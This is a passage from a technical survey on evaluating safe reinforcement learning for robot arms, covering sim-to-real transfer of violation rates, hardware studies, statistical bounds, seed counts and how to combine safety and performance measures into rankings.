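Most of the evidence on whether safety slows learning or lowers performance comes from simulators. How useful it is for a physical robot depends on three separate claims. The first is that a policy trained or tested in simulation still does the task on the robot. The second is that methods rank the same, so the best method in simulation is also the best on the robot. The third and most demanding is that the violation rate stays the same, so a policy that breaks a limit in 2% of simulated episodes does so in about 2% of real ones.

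Any of these can hold without the others. If every method's success rate is 30 percentage points lower on the physical arm than in simulation, the ranking stays the same, but perhaps no policy is good enough to use. The ranking is enough for choosing between methods, but deciding whether to let the arm work unsupervised near a glass requires knowing the violation rate.

### Why violation rates are hardest to predict

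Small errors in a simulator change rare events much more than typical ones. In the invented example below, two policies push the box, and the peak force in each episode follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The box moves if the force exceeds 5 newtons, and the safety limit is 20 newtons. The real table has more friction than the simulated one, so both policies push 3 newtons harder on the real one.

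| Invented figures | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak force in the simulator | 14 N | 12 N |
| Standard deviation | 2 N | 3 N |
| Episodes in which the box moves, simulator or arm | Over 99% | 99% or more |
| Episodes above 20 N, simulator | 0.13% | 0.38% |
| Episodes above 20 N, arm | 6.7% | 4.8% |

Task success hardly changes, but A's violation rate rises about fiftyfold. The safety ranking also reverses, because B pushes more gently on average but with more variable force than A.

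Several things can cause such a shift. A simulator uses an estimated friction value and a simplified model of contact to calculate whether a box sticks, slides or tips. Delay adds to the error. If 50 milliseconds pass between the camera image and the motor command, an arm moving at 0.2 m/s is 1 cm further along than the policy assumes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, also list errors in the estimated positions of the robot and the obstacles, errors in following a planned path, and collisions between the points where the planner checked that path.

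A 1 cm error rarely matters when the target is a 10 cm square, but it matters when the arm passes a glass with 1 cm to spare. Training can make a safety violation more likely, because maximising return within a cost budget can push a policy to use the whole budget. Even a small extra cost on the physical arm then exceeds it.

### Twelve matched settings

The most direct comparison comes from Peng and colleagues, who tested their three strongest fine-tuned vision-language-action models on similar scenes in both the ManiGuard simulator and on a physical Franka arm. In the clutter scene, the arm had to pick an object out of crowded tableware. In the drawer scene, a shortened version of the Cabinet task, it had to open a drawer and leave its path clear without knocking anything over.

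Each policy had 30 trials in a familiar version of each scene and 30 in a changed version, both in the simulator and on the arm. In half of the changed trials the target object looked different, and in the other half the objects were in different places. This made twelve settings, with 360 trials in the simulator and 360 on the arm. The table shows how many of the 30 trials in each setting had each outcome, with the simulator count first.

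| Scene | Policy | Success | Safe success | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | π0.5 | 24 / 26 | 24 / 26 | 0 / 0 |
| | π0 | 23 / 20 | 23 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 10 / 4 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 18 / 27 | 18 / 13 | 0 / 17 |
| | π0 | 15 / 18 | 15 / 8 | 0 / 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 8 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 16 |
| Drawer, familiar | π0.5 | 13 / 16 | 12 / 16 | 6 / 4 |
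| | π0 | 9 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 9 / 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 12 / 21 |
| Drawer, changed | π0.5 | 8 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 4 / 19 |
| | π0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 9 / 4 |
| All settings | | 131 / 134 | 127 / 102 | 46 / 123 |

Across the twelve settings, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for violations. A correlation of 1 means the two rates lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. These figures are rough because there are only twelve settings, with 95% intervals of about 0.70 to 0.97 for task success and −0.51 to 0.63 for violations.

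Overall task success in this study was also similar in the simulator (36%) and on the arm (37%), which a high correlation doesn't guarantee. But the violation rate rose from 13% in the simulator to 34% on the arm.

In the clutter scene, the simulator recorded no violations in 180 trials, while the arm had 57. Without that scene, the correlation between violations in the simulator and on the arm is still only 0.02 across the six drawer settings. In the changed drawer scene, GR00T had the most violations in the simulator and the fewest on the arm, while the reverse was true of π0.5.

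The ranking by safe success was the same in the simulator and on the physical arm. π0.5 came first, π0 second and GR00T third in both versions of both scenes. But three policies have only six possible orders, and the order never changed, so the four matches are closer to one successful prediction than to four separate ones. Some of the gaps between policies also depend on a single trial.

The simulator results pointed to the right policy but made it look safer than it was. In the changed clutter scene, π0.5 completed 27 of 30 trials on the physical arm, compared with 18 in the simulator. It broke a rule in 14 of those 27 trials, but had no violations in the simulator.

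Part of the mismatch may come from differences between the tests. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and the scoring differed. Software checked the rules against the exact state of every object in the simulator, while an operator scored the trials on the physical arm. An operator may count a wobble that the software would ignore, or miss an object that falls behind another. Stricter scoring is unlikely to explain the clutter result, because the operator recorded no violations by π0.5 and π0 in 60 trials of the familiar scene but 37 in 60 trials of the changed one.

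The simulator predicted how a policy would fail on the physical robot better than it predicted how often. For example, GR00T sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the physical arm. However, all three policies had learned by imitation, so the study doesn't test whether a ranking of safe reinforcement learning methods in simulation would hold on the physical robot.

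### Do safer methods stay safer on the arm?

Other hardware tests compare a method designed for safety with one that isn't. Balaji and colleagues trained imitation policies in OopsieVerse for two tasks and ran them on a Franka arm without further training. The tasks were putting a cereal box on a shelf among fragile objects and pouring at least 10 millilitres of water into a cup near a laptop. For each task, one policy learned from demonstrations by operators who saw no damage readings, and the other learned only from demonstrations that passed the 95-point health filter described earlier.

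A real bottle has no health score, so the safety measure was a count of visible harm, such as toppled objects and water on the laptop. Each method had ten trials per task.

| Both tasks together, 20 trials per method | Demonstrations without damage readings | Demonstrations filtered by health |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 70% | 75% |
| Completed safely | 5% | 65% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 75% | 15% |

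The completion rates are almost the same, but harm occurred in 13 of the 14 completions without filtering and in 2 of the 15 with it. Chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 20 trials, because the 95% intervals for the rate of unsafe behaviour don't overlap. They are 51% to 91% without filtering and 3% to 38% with it. The policies received the objects' positions instead of camera images, so differences between simulated and real images didn't affect them.

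*SafeDojo* compares the seven methods from its SafeLIBERO tests on five physical tasks: moving a bowl to a plate, picking out an apple, putting bread in a toaster, stacking blocks, and stacking blocks with two arms. A box stood in the arm's path, and touching it made a trial count as unsafe. Each method had ten trials per task. Training included 50 collision-free demonstrations per task from the real robot, so the results don't show how well a purely simulated policy would transfer.

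The last two columns give the share of successes without a collision, on SafeLIBERO's Level I tasks and on the arm.

| Method | Task success, arm | Safe success, arm | Safe share, simulator | Safe share, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 10% | 75% | 50% |
| AEGIS (filter) | 18% | 16% | 88% | 89% |
| PPO | 36% | 14% | 74% | 39% |
| SafeVLA (cost constraint) | 40% | 36% | 83% | 90% |
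| WMPO | 52% | 18% | 74% | 35% |
| WoVR | 66% | 22% | 74% | 33% |
| SafeDojo (cost constraint) | 76% | 70% | 83% | 92% |

The three methods with a filter or a cost constraint had the highest safe share both in simulation and on the physical arm, but their lead was much larger on the arm. The simulated results therefore predicted which methods would be safer on the arm but underestimated the difference, perhaps partly because the physical tests always put the obstacle in the arm's path.

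Six of the seven methods ranked in the same order by task success on Level I and on the arm. The exception, WoVR, rose from sixth place to second. WoVR may have been at a disadvantage in simulation, where it trained one policy for each group of four tasks while WMPO and SafeDojo trained one for each task. SafeDojo and SafeVLA ranked first and second by safe success on both Level I and the arm. The order of the other five on the arm is unreliable because each had only 5 to 11 safe successes in 50 trials.

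Yang and colleagues' hardware test closely resembles the box task. In their method, a reinforcement learning policy chooses a nearby point, a planner computes a path to it that avoids the obstacles, and a separate controller follows the path. They compared this method with TRPO-Lagrangian on a Franka arm, using policies trained only in a simulator with matching object sizes. The fingertip had to push a box into a goal area within 60 steps, without entering marked hazard zones or getting stuck on a pillar.

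On the physical robot, each method had one attempt at each of ten layouts. The planning method succeeded in eight and TRPO-Lagrangian in none, and neither incurred any safety cost. The TRPO-Lagrangian arm moved towards the box but never got it to the goal. In simulation, TRPO-Lagrangian had succeeded in at most 11% of episodes on any of six pushing tasks, compared with 55% to 88% for the planning method. The ranking and the approximate success rates therefore carried over to the physical robot. In this kind of task, the cost depends only on the robot's position and the box may pass through a hazard zone without penalty, so a cost of zero is little evidence that the arm handled the box safely.

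In the 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, teams developed their players in an idealised simulator. The organisers then evaluated them in a modified simulator with disturbances such as measurement noise and loss of the puck's position. Players received penalties for breaking joint or table limits and for computing too slowly, and the best ones went on to run on physical KUKA arms. The organisers' 2024 retrospective concludes that players combining learning with engineering knowledge outperformed those that relied on data alone. A second simulator can't reproduce a real table, but it can expose methods that work only when the model is exact. Performance can depend heavily on the model's accuracy, as the ATACOM policy's sharp drop in scoring on the physical table shows.

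### What a clean record proves

A policy that breaks a limit with probability p in each trial gets through n trials without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the violation rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials, all without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
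|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The ten clean trials in the box-pushing test are therefore compatible with a violation rate of one in four episodes. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 299 clean trials, or about ten hours at two minutes each. If one violation occurs, it requires 473 trials.

Researchers need about 2,300 trials per method, or roughly 155 hours for the pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 1% and 2%. Hardware tests of 10 to 50 trials can distinguish a dangerous method from a fairly safe one, but they are too small to rank two fairly safe methods reliably.

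Researchers can learn more from each trial by recording how close the arm came to the force limit. If the limit is 20 newtons, thirty measurements of peak force show whether the arm usually peaks near 8 newtons or near 18, while a count of violations would be zero in both cases. Estimating the chance of exceeding the limit from these measurements still requires an assumption about how the extreme values are distributed.

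The upper limits also apply only to the conditions tested. In Peng and colleagues' familiar clutter scene, π0.5 and π0 each ran 30 trials on the arm without breaking a rule, which puts the upper limit on the violation rate at about 10%. When the target looked different or the objects had moved, the two policies broke a rule in 57% and 67% of trials. More clean trials in the familiar scene would have lowered the limit without revealing these violations.

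### Training for a simulator that is wrong

Domain randomisation, a common way to prepare for the real robot, means training in many versions of the simulator with different friction, mass and other physical properties. Methods with a cost budget usually limit the average cost over all these versions. The cost on the real robot can still exceed the budget, because the robot may be harder to control safely than the average version or differ from all of them.

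As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty for situations in which the simulators disagree. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the policy in a simulator with randomly chosen physical properties.
2. At each step, give the same state and action to n other simulators with different properties.
3. Measure how much their predictions of the next state vary.
4. Add this variance, multiplied by a weight λ, to the cost.
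5. Train the policy with any method that can handle a cost budget.

The new cost is

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

where s′ᵢ,ⱼ is simulator i's prediction for component j of the next state, such as the position of the box. Suppose four simulators predict that a push on the open table will move the box to 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1 cm. The variance is 0.005. Near a raised edge, where the box may jam or tip, they predict 8, 10, 10 and 12 cm, and the variance is 2, or 400 times as much. The policy then has a reason to keep the box away from the edge, even if no simulator records any harm there.

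The argument for safety starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{D}$$

C_real is the expected discounted cost on the real robot, and C_sim is the expected discounted cost over the simulators. D̄ is the average mismatch between simulated and real motion in a single step, and L_C measures how fast the expected future cost changes with the robot's state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is 99 times L_C. If L_C is 10 per metre, an average mismatch of 1 millimetre per step can add almost 1 to the discounted cost.

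Since nobody knows the true mismatch before running the robot, As and colleagues use the simulators' disagreement in its place. They prove that the real robot stays within the budget if the mismatch is bounded and λ is large enough for the penalty to cover it. How large λ must be depends on the real robot. If all the simulators leave out the same effect, such as a snagging cable, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be small. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, not the cost of each episode.

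The hardware tests ran each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot. SPiDR stayed within the safety limit on both. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the real robots. SPiDR performed about as well as domain randomisation on the Go1 and better on the car, where its slower driving avoided overshooting the target. RAMU, another method designed to withstand model errors, followed its commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial.

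These are strong results for transfer without real-world training data, but neither robot had an arm or handled an object. Disagreement among simulators could be especially useful in manipulation, where their predictions diverge as soon as contact begins, but it could also make the arm avoid contact that the task requires.

Limits that the robot must never break are harder to transfer than a limit on average cost. As Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, point out, a small mismatch usually adds a small amount to an average, but it can take a policy that always stayed inside the safe region across its boundary. They study policies trained in a simplified model in which the robot carries out part of each command instantly and perfectly. On the full system, a low-level controller has to follow those commands,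 and the chance of staying safe throughout a run is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D)$$

Here δ is the permitted chance of leaving the safe region in the simplified model, and L measures how strongly tracking errors affect the robot's motion. The initial tracking error is e₀, and α is the share of the error that remains after one step. β sets how much error the controller adds when a command changes, and D bounds the total change in commands during the run.

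Suppose δ is 1%, L is 0.5 and e₀ + βD is 0.03. A controller that removes half its error at each step (α = 0.5) guarantees a 96% chance of staying safe, while one that removes a tenth (α = 0.9) guarantees 84%. The same policy can therefore be safe on one robot and unsafe on another with a slower controller.

Rabiei and colleagues illustrate the result with a quadrotor drone. Their proof assumes that the drone's position doesn't affect how it tilts. The equivalent assumption for an arm would often fail during pushing, because a jammed box pushes back on the joints.

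### What else decides real use

On a physical robot, a policy also depends on equipment that simulation doesn't require. Balaji and colleagues' policies need the position of every relevant object, so a real arm needs sensors to measure those positions. Cameras need calibration, and a knock to the camera mount can shift every estimate at once.

Poor sensing can reduce performance even when the robot stays safe. In one simulated pushing task, Yang and colleagues gave their planner exact obstacle positions instead of noisy measurements. Reward rose from 4.3 to 10, while the safety cost was zero in both cases.

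A method can be unusable on a physical robot if it can't compute actions at the required control rate. Yang and colleagues report that computing an action takes 0.083 seconds on average with a planner, compared with 0.00017 seconds with TRPO-Lagrangian. The longest delay is well above that average, because the planner runs only once every ten steps and takes 0.76 seconds each time. An arm that kept moving at 0.1 m/s during that time would travel 7.6 cm on an outdated plan. The arm can stop and wait, but then the task takes longer, and neither the success rate nor the cost measures this delay.

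In a laboratory trial, somebody also resets the scene and can press the stop button. A factory or a home may have nobody watching, so a policy that stops safely but needs human help once an hour may be unusable there.

Industrial arms that work near people also have to meet safety standards. The main one is ISO 10218, whose 2025 revision has one part for the robot itself and another for the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. The same arm and policy may therefore need different protection when carrying a knife than when carrying a sponge.

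For work in which a robot may touch a person, the revision incorporates guidance from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that sets force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. The force limit for a hand is 140 newtons if the robot clamps it and 280 newtons for a brief impact. A sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit at a much lower force. None of the hardware tests described above measured contact with people, so a low violation rate doesn't show that a robot meets these limits.

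Where contact isn't acceptable, the arm needs the kind of stopping distance described earlier for shields, plus an allowance for sensor error in the positions of the person and the arm. The standard also limits speed to 250 millimetres per second when someone inside the protected area operates the robot in manual reduced-speed mode. A certified controller usually enforces such limits independently of the learned policy. If the controller slows an arm that learned to push the box at 1 m/s, the box may stick where it used to slide, so researchers should repeat the comparison with the controller's limits switched on.

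## Can the measures be compared fairly and combined into one ranking?

A method can come out ahead in a comparison because its training runs were lucky, its developers spent longer tuning it, or it had help the other methods lacked. Researchers can rule out much of this with more runs and matched conditions. But any single ranking also depends on a judgment that no experiment can settle, which is how much harm is acceptable in exchange for an extra completed task.

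### How many training runs are enough

The same method can learn a good policy with one random seed and fail with another. To measure this variation on CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of every task. They then calculated the width of the 95% confidence interval around a method's average final score when fewer seeds are used. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three seeds, an average score of 50 has an interval of roughly 30 to 70, so another method that scores 60 may be no better.

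Some tasks need more seeds than others. With ten seeds, the interval extended about 5% to either side on two navigation tasks, but about 30% on three harder tasks, including one in which a mobile robot pushes a block.

For n runs with average score x̄ and standard deviation s, a common confidence interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The factor t_n comes from Student's t distribution and is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. If three runs score 60, 70 and 80, the standard deviation is 10 and the interval is 45 to 95. Ten runs with the same average and standard deviation give an interval of 63 to 77.

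A narrow interval from a few runs can be misleading. On CRAX's arm and pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. If one training run in five fails, there is about a 51% chance that three runs include no failure, in which case their scores don't show that the method can fail. With ten runs, the chance is 11%. The effect of using few runs can be large. On CRAX's arm task, P3O with its default settings earned an average reward of 31 in a test with three seeds and 99 in the main comparison with ten, after the same number of training steps.

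Extra test trials don't make up for too few training runs. Suppose a researcher trains five policies in separate runs and tests each 100 times. Four succeed in 95% of trials and one in 20%, so the average is 80%. Treating the 500 trials as independent gives a confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. But the next training run could produce another poor policy, and more trials of the same five policies wouldn't show how often that happens.

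### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

The Student's t interval for those five policies would run from 38% to 122%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends bootstrap intervals by default. It recommends Student's t where the distribution of scores allows it, because the bootstrap usually needs more data to give a tight interval.

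*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) combines the bootstrap with a summary score called the interquartile mean. To calculate it, researchers put the scores from all tasks on a common scale, pool all runs, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. For eight runs that score 0, 10, 60, 62, 66, 68, 70 and 300, the ordinary mean is 79.5, mostly because of the run that scored 300. The interquartile mean is 64, the average of 60, 62, 66 and 68.

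The interval takes four steps:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% interval.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the procedure against 200 runs of one method on Atari video games. The intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per task, but too narrow with three. The bootstrap only resamples existing runs, so it can't account for a kind of failure that did not occur in any of them.

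The interquartile mean was designed to summarize reward, and it can hide a dangerous policy when researchers apply it to cost. If seven of eight policies have a cost of 10 and the eighth has a cost of 400, the interquartile mean is 10. The ordinary mean is 58.75, but a robot's owner needs to know about the worst run. Researchers should therefore also report the mean and the worst runs when they measure safety.

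Comparing many methods also makes false differences more likely. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would find 1.4 false differences on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.

### One setting can reverse the order

CRAX took its default settings from software tuned for walking robots without safety limits. To see how much this mattered, Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting at a time and retrained four methods with three seeds each. One setting was PPO's clip value, which limits how far an update can change the policy. The table shows reward and cost on the pushing task, where the cost budget is 25.

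| Method | Clip value 0.3 (default) | Clip value 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 / 24.6 | 81.2 / 24.9 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 31.4 / 25.2 | 81.4 / 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 82.1 / 25.9 |
| FOCOPS (has no clip value) | 50.3 / 24.2 | – |

With the default clip value, FOCOPS has the highest reward and PPO-Lagrangian the lowest. With the lower clip value, the other three methods overtake FOCOPS, but of the three, only PPO-Lagrangian stays within the budget. Three seeds are few, but chance is unlikely to explain the change, because all three methods improved by a similar amount and a clip value of 0.2 already raised their rewards to between 67 and 75.

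A fair comparison gives each method the same number of attempts to find good settings, because identical settings can favor some methods over others. When Tomilin and colleagues raised the entropy coefficient, a bonus for varied actions, from 0.005 to 0.02, the rewards of the three PPO-based methods rose to between 70 and 75, while that of FOCOPS fell to 29. Changing a setting specific to FOCOPS raised its reward to 71 in a separate, longer test.

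Researchers can also show how the result depends on those attempts. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a simulated robot in a maze, using a protocol by Jackson and colleagues. The expected success rate of the best settings found was 80% after 35 evaluation episodes of search and 84% after 200. A curve of success rate against search length shows whether a method needs a long search to do well.

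The runs used to choose settings should be separate from those in the final comparison. If 20 settings are equally good and chance moves each one's average by about 10 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 19 points better than it is. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) avoids this by tuning with seeds 100 to 109 and evaluating with seeds 1 to 10 in its main tests.

On a physical arm, tuning also takes robot time and causes damage. Trying ten settings with three seeds each takes 30 hours if each run lasts one hour. If each run also breaks two glasses, the robot breaks 60 before the reported training run begins.

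### What else to match

Every method should start with the same prior data and the same policy, as PPO and SafeVLA did on SafeLIBERO. If only one of them had started from collision-free demonstrations, nobody could tell whether its safety came from the constraint or from the data.

The training budget should match too, but whether to measure it in steps or computing time depends on where the robot learns. Tomilin and colleagues gave SAC and PPO the same 500 million steps on CRAX's arm task. SAC reuses each step about 16 times on average, and its training took 41 minutes compared with 13 for PPO. On a physical arm, where steps are slow and can break things, it is fairer to compare methods at equal steps. In a simulator, a researcher may care more about equal computing time.

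Access to a model or a human is harder to equalise because some methods can't work without it. A barrier filter needs the position of the glass, and HIL-SERL needs an operator. Researchers can give the same information to every method that can use it, for example by adding the glass's exact position to a learned policy's inputs. Where that is impossible, they can report how much help each method used, such as the hours of operator time or of work on the model. The comparison is then between whole systems, so it doesn't show which learning algorithm is better.

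### Three ways to combine the measures

One method Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the invented box-task comparison, Quick succeeded in 85% of simulated trials and had a violation in 8%. Strong had 96% success and 25% violations, and Careful had 74% success and 2% violations. None of the three dominates another, but Quick would dominate a fourth policy with 80% success and 10% violations. Removing dominated methods requires no judgement about the value of safety, but it often leaves several methods to choose from.

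A weighted sum puts a price on harm:

$$\text{score} = \text{success rate} - h \times \text{violation rate}$$

Here h is the harm from one violation, measured in completed tasks. Strong has the highest score if h is below 0.65, Quick if h is between 0.65 and 1.83, and Careful if h is above 1.83. A weighted sum can also fail to rank a reasonable compromise first, whatever the weights. If Quick's success rate were 79%, it would not rank first at any value of h, although neither of the other methods would dominate it.

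The third way is to set a threshold, such as a cost budget, and rank only the methods that meet it, so the winner can change with the threshold.

CRAX's summary results show how much the choice of rule matters. CRAX has 24 settings, made up of eight tasks at three levels each. In each setting, the winner is the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25.

| Method | Wins | Settings within the budget |
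|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 (71%) |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 (83%) |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 (58%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 (96%) |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 | 3 (12%) |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 19 (79%) |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 12 (50%) |
| PPOSauté (policy sees the budget left) | 1 | 6 (25%) |

P3O has the most wins, and PPO-Lagrangian has the best safety record. If we keep only the methods that are safe in at least 80% of settings and rank those by wins, FOCOPS comes first. These three are the only methods in the table that no other method dominates, so the data alone are not enough to choose among them.

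### Why none of these rules is neutral

Counting wins ignores how large they are. P3O won the hardest walking task for a six-legged robot with a reward of 0.1, while the other safe methods earned 0.0. The count also gives every task the same weight, which matters when choosing a method for a robot arm. FOCOPS won four of the six settings that involve reaching with an arm or pushing a block, and P3O won none.

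The safety percentage depends on an exact cutoff, a cost of 25. On the easiest navigation task, FOCOPS had the highest reward of any constrained method, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, although a difference of 0.2 in cost is well within chance variation. If costs up to 27 counted as safe, CRPO would be safe in 88% of settings instead of 58%. P3O would also reach 88%, with seven wins to FOCOPS's six, so it would replace FOCOPS under the rule that requires 80% safety. The methods trained with a budget of 25, so this recount shows only how sensitive the ranking is to the cutoff.

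Weighted sums have a similar weakness when the measures have no common unit. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) compare safe reinforcement learning methods on planning problems such as scheduling power plants. They remove dominated methods, rescale reward and violations to between 0 and 1, and score the remaining methods with 101 weights. The method that leads for the largest range of weights counts as best. This avoids relying on a single weight, but they warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and favour methods with high reward.

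The same thing happens with CRAX's table, where the order of P3O and FOCOPS depends on whether the scale includes methods that nobody would choose. Suppose a method's score is the average of its wins and its safe settings, each scaled from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best. Among P3O, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian alone, FOCOPS leads with 0.58, and the other two have 0.50. With all eight methods included, P3O leads with 0.85, ahead of FOCOPS with 0.78. Plain PPO was safe in only three settings, so including it stretches the safety scale and shrinks the gap between the safety scores of P3O and FOCOPS.

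Another approach is to compare the policies in pairs and rank the one that does better on most measures higher. In the box task, Quick learns fastest, followed by Strong and then Careful. If Quick's task success were 70% instead of 85%, Quick would beat Strong on learning speed and violations, Strong would beat Careful on learning speed and success, and Careful would beat Quick on success and violations. Each policy would lose to another on two of the three measures, so there would be no overall winner.

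Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects in a language model benchmark that records accuracy and several measures of efficiency. Ranking models by average position avoids cycles, but with this method, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. With at least three methods and two measures, no rule that uses only the order of the methods on each measure can meet all of these conditions:

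- It gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever the results are.
- If every measure puts one method ahead of another, so does the ranking.
- No single measure always decides.
- The order of two methods doesn't depend on how any other method did.

Majority voting among the measures gives a consistent ranking if the methods can be placed in a line so that each measure ranks one method highest and the others lower the further they are from it. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real results often fit this pattern. The original box-task figures do, with the methods ordered from bold to cautious as Strong, Quick and Careful. Quick wins the vote, and Strong comes second. But the vote gives learning speed the same weight as violations, which would be a poor choice for an arm that works near people.

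A fixed penalty for each violation avoids cycles in the ranking and doesn't depend on which other methods are compared, because it uses the size of the differences as well as their order. However, someone has to choose how large the penalty should be.

### Ratings by experts

Zhang and colleagues report that the literature has no common benchmark that tests different approaches to safety on the same contact-rich task under matched conditions, so they rated six families of methods from 1 to 5 on six axes.

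| Axis | A score of 1 means | A score of 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of guarantee | Only test results support it | The robot provably stays within hard limits |
| Independence from a model | Needs an accurate model | Needs no model, or learns one |
| Online efficiency | Heavy calculation while the robot runs | Most calculation happens beforehand |
| Adjustable caution | Very cautious, with few settings | The user can set the level of risk |
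| Scalability | Struggles with complex robots or many contacts | Handles them in real time |
| Data efficiency | Needs a lot of data | Needs little data to be safe |

In the survey, two authors independently scored each family, using written descriptions of what 1, 3 and 5 mean on each axis, and settled disagreements by discussion. They also explain their scores. A control barrier filter, for example, rates highly for its guarantee but poorly for independence from a model, so an engineer without an accurate model of the task can rule out such filters early.

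The survey states that these ratings are not benchmark measurements. The raters drew on studies with different robots, tasks and assumptions. Their agreement shows that they interpreted those studies in the same way, but a new experiment might not confirm the ratings. The scores also give only an order, so the difference between 1 and 3 may not equal the difference between 3 and 5, and an average over the axes has no clear meaning. None of the axes measures task success, violation rate or performance on a physical robot.

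Zhang and colleagues plot the ratings as hexagons. A hexagon's area depends on the order of its axes, so the largest hexagon does not necessarily represent the best method. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 enclose about twice the area of the same ratings arranged as 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 1.

### One score or a full profile

One argument for a single score is that a buyer has to choose one method. Readers of a long table will weigh its rows in their heads, and a published formula at least makes the weights visible. A program that tunes settings automatically also needs one number to maximise, and Zhang and colleagues accept combined scores for that purpose. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat each task as a voter that ranks the methods, which avoids adding up scores in different units. They found that this can be more robust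 in practice than Elo, the rating system used in chess.

The case for a full profile is that users weigh harm differently, so two users can rightly choose different methods from the same results. A single score also doesn't show why a method did badly. It may have dropped objects, pressed too hard or hardly moved. For final results, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting successes and violations side by side. They also recommend showing overall figures, variation between runs, and single episodes in detail, such as the force recorded during one insertion.

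Performance profiles, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, reduce the problem of arbitrary cutoffs by showing the share of runs that score above each possible value. A similar curve for contact force would show the share of trials above 10, 20 or 30 newtons, so each user could apply their own limit.

Publishing a method's results on every measure is better than publishing only a combined score, because readers can calculate any score from the full results but can't recover those results from a score. However, researchers can emphasise whichever measure favours their method. They can prevent this by stating before the tests which measure will decide the ranking and what weight or threshold they will use.

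The table sets out what a comparison of manipulation methods could report. It builds on Zhang and colleagues' minimum list, which includes contact force and the tuning procedure. In simulation, each method should have at least ten training runs. If hardware allows only three, the report should show each run separately.

| Measure | Unit | Uncertainty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Steps and robot hours to reach a stated success rate | Median and range over training runs, and the number of runs that never reached it |
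| Harm during training | Violations and broken objects per run, including prior data and tuning | Mean with 95% interval, and the worst run |
| Task success | % of test trials | 95% interval that resamples training runs first, then trials |
| Safe success | % of test trials | As for task success |
| Violations | % of all trials, and % of trials in which the robot touched an object | As for task success, or the 95% upper limit if there were none |
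| Severity | Peak contact force in newtons, and objects damaged per 100 trials | Median, average of the worst 5% of trials, and maximum |
| Changes by a safety filter | % of steps | Range over training runs |
| Calculation time | Milliseconds per action, next to the time available | Longest time recorded |
| Human help | Minutes of steering, watching and resetting per run | Each run |
| Physical robot | Successes, safe successes and violations out of the number of trials | 95% interval for each rate, for each trained policy |
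| Tuning effort | Number of settings tried, their ranges and the seeds used | Final score against number of settings tried |
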